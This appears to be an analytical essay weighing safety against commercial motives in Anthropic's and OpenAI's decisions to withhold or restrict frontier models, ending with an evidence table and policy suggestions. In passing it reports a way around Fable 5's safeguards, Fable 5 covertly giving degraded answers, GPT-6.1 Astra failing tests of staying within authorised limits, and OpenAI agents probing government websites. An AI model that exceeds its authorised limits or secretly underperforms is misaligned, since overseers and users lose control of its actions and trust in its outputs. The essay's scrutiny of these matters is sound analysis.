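Other critics thought that Anthropic was advertising. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote that he felt "we were played". His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic* argues that the model was only somewhat better than its predecessors. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic was building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public. It replies to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who had argued that withholding Mythos was very costly and that releasing it might push Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

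Wiblin's figure is hard to reconcile with the shortage of computing power, since Anthropic could not have earned money from customers it lacked the capacity to serve. If the shortage was as severe as the leaked draft implies, waiting cost Anthropic much less than he supposed, so the delay is weak evidence about its motives.

As Zvi points out, dozens of large technology and security companies were about to try the model, so if Anthropic had invented the model's abilities for publicity, as some claim, the lie would soon have backfired. But a true claim can also be good publicity. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes security experts who agreed that the abilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims, so Anthropic may have described a real danger in the terms that suited it best.

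### The public release and the four months

On 9 June Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users received the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

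Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Stratechery asks why a company that considered the model so dangerous released it at all, and then resisted a government that was restricting it. By October, Anthropic was again offering its most capable models to security professionals, in three tiers of access.

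That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that keeping the company's Mythos-class models from general release between February and June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to the leak of an AI safety bill.

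The delay Anthropic chose may have been closer to nine weeks, from the April announcement to the June release, than to four months. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger at hacking, according to Epoch AI, so the February version was not a finished product. Anthropic also kept using the model internally, so it gave up sales but not the model's help with its own research.

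The delay did give defenders some time. Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become slower than finding them. Defenders benefit only from the repairs, and Anthropic's count does not show how many flaws they had fixed by June.

### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 notified users when it passed a question about hacking to the weaker model. For requests about building advanced AI, such as designing the systems that train large models, Anthropic had instead arranged for Fable 5 to give worse answers than it could, without notifying the user. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about three requests in 10,000, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000.

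Anthropic disclosed all this in the 319-page system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that criticism began within hours of the release. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Requests about building advanced AI now either go openly to Opus 4.8 or are refused by Fable 5.

The company's reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It had raised the same concern in a February risk report, so it did not invent this reason at the time of the launch. Secrecy may also serve a safety purpose, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works.

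Critics saw the limit as an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic also had a strong interest in staying ahead, since it had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the company's value at $965 billion. *Behold Mythos!*, from the newsletter The Batch, compares the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to write competing programs on Windows, and objects even to the visible version of the limit.

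If Anthropic was worried about the overall pace of AI research, it should have limited its own use too. If it was worried about careless developers in particular, it should have exempted careful ones, and nothing in the system card suggests that it did. The evidence therefore favours a competitive motive somewhat more here than in the case of Mythos Preview, although a company that believes it is the most careful developer could sincerely want to slow all the others.

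Stratechery argues more generally that Anthropic really believes its safety arguments, and that they also keep turning out to be good for business. It notes that the company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, including data from customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said this would help it catch people trying to get around the safeguards, and that it would not train models on the data. The data would be valuable if the company changed its mind.

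Anthropic disclosed the limit in its own system card and reversed the policy in a day. Without that disclosure, users might not have noticed the limit for a long time, because it affected so few requests and the answers still looked helpful. A less candid developer could have left the passage out and avoided the criticism.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

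Amodei's defence of Anthropic in October suggests why. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and other companies have to match it. He says this works only if Anthropic is at the frontier. On that view, if Anthropic paused and lost its lead, less careful developers would set the standard.

Critics think Anthropic gave up a promise when keeping it became expensive. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an account of the exchange by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Calvin's complaints included quiet changes to safety commitments. Calvin also argued that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same conduct by OpenAI as proof of greed. The word "quiet" is only partly fair, because Anthropic announced the new version of its commitments, though without a marked-up copy showing what had changed.

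The new condition bears on the company's motives because it limits the promise to pause to times when the company has a long lead, which is when a developer loses least by waiting. The condition also makes some sense for safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and a laggard that stops may simply be overtaken.

The timing adds to the suspicion, because the new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use. A revision that large must have taken longer to write than one model took to test, so the model did not necessarily cause it. But Anthropic already knew that the model was unusually capable, since it had arranged a special 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to wide use. Anthropic later concluded in the system card that Mythos Preview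 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic's compliance with the new version is also in dispute. The policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a much more capable model. Anthropic did so on 7 April, but by then many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, another forum post, argues that the duty began when the first outsiders got access. It is also unclear whether this early access triggered California's reporting duty, which exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation. Partners scanning their own software look more like users than evaluators, though Anthropic could reply that it was still learning what the model could do.

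### How competitors responded

OpenAI partly imitated Anthropic. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.5 while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Some people cited the uneventful launch as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to tell the two models apart.

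OpenAI had presumably planned the launch of GPT-5.5 before April, so these events don't show that it released the model sooner because Anthropic was waiting. They do show why one company gains only limited time by holding a model back. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. A freely available model had therefore nearly caught up within about six months of Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic had held its model back for two of those months.

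OpenAI restricted its next flagship in a similar way. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI had published the danger levels beforehand, which makes its decision easier to check than Anthropic's in April. However, the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives than it would have been a year earlier. Once the leading developers all restrict hacking tools, a company that didn't would look reckless, so a commercial developer has a strong reason to follow.

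GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI withheld the whole model. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Advertising is an unlikely motive, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a purely commercial company might also have waited, both for that reason and because another accident after the attack on Hugging Face would have brought more legal trouble.

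OpenAI had also restricted itself. The Associated Press reported that, a few days earlier, the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Fear of lawsuits or concern for the public could equally explain the pause, but a wish for publicity could not.

Companies keep some models internal without announcing them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included results for an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to other developers. Anthropic is very unlikely to have held the model back for publicity, because it revealed the model only in a long technical report.

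### Which facts would have settled the motive

The table applies the relevant observations from signalling theory to each case. It omits whether safety staff got the resources they needed for these decisions, because no public information shows this.

| Case | Evidence of caution | Evidence of another motive | Fact that would have settled it | Does a current law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
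| **GPT-2** | OpenAI had a finished model and no customers to impress | Waiting cost almost nothing | OpenAI's private forecast of misuse | No; the model is far too small for any of these laws |
| **Mythos Preview** | Partners could use it only for security; maintainers of free software got help | Too little computing power; wide internal use continued | How much capacity was free in April, and when the safeguards passed their tests | No |
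| **Fable 5's hidden limit** | Anthropic had raised the concern in February and disclosed the limit | It did not limit its own research | Whether a careful rival could get an exemption | No; California asks about restrictions on use, but not who is exempt |
| **Pause pledge** | A lone pause may only help careless rivals | A costly promise disappeared as a much stronger model arrived | Whether the old rule would have stopped Mythos Preview | Not directly; confidential reports on internal risk might show it |
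| **GPT-6 Astra** | OpenAI had published the danger levels beforehand | Restricting hacking tools had become normal | Who gets full access, and on what terms | No |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | OpenAI gave up a planned product and restricted its own training | A disobedient agent is a defective product and a legal risk | The test results, and the score that would allow a release | Not publicly |

Safety concerns and a shortage of computing power could both explain why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Concern about hacking explains the restrictions on partners, while the shortage makes it doubtful that Anthropic gave up as much as Amodei claims. Monthly figures for spare computing power would have done more to settle the dispute than further documentation of the model, but the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require developers to publish such figures or explain why they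 delayed a release.

The timing of the model reports those laws require is also a problem. They are due only around release, so a developer that shelves a model altogether owes the public no report on it. California's confidential summaries of internal risk may cover a shelved model, but only if staff keep using it. A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring a short public notice whenever a developer cites safety as its reason for delaying or restricting a model. The notice would give the test result that led to the decision and the result that would end the delay or restriction. However, a developer could avoid the notice by giving no reason.

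Anthropic's record on legislation is also inconclusive. Amodei counts its role in California's SB 53 among the nine costly decisions. According to 凤凰网, Calvin replies that the federal bill Anthropic was promoting in October would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. A company worried mainly about safety could still prefer one national rule, so the test is whether that rule is as strict as the state laws it would replace.
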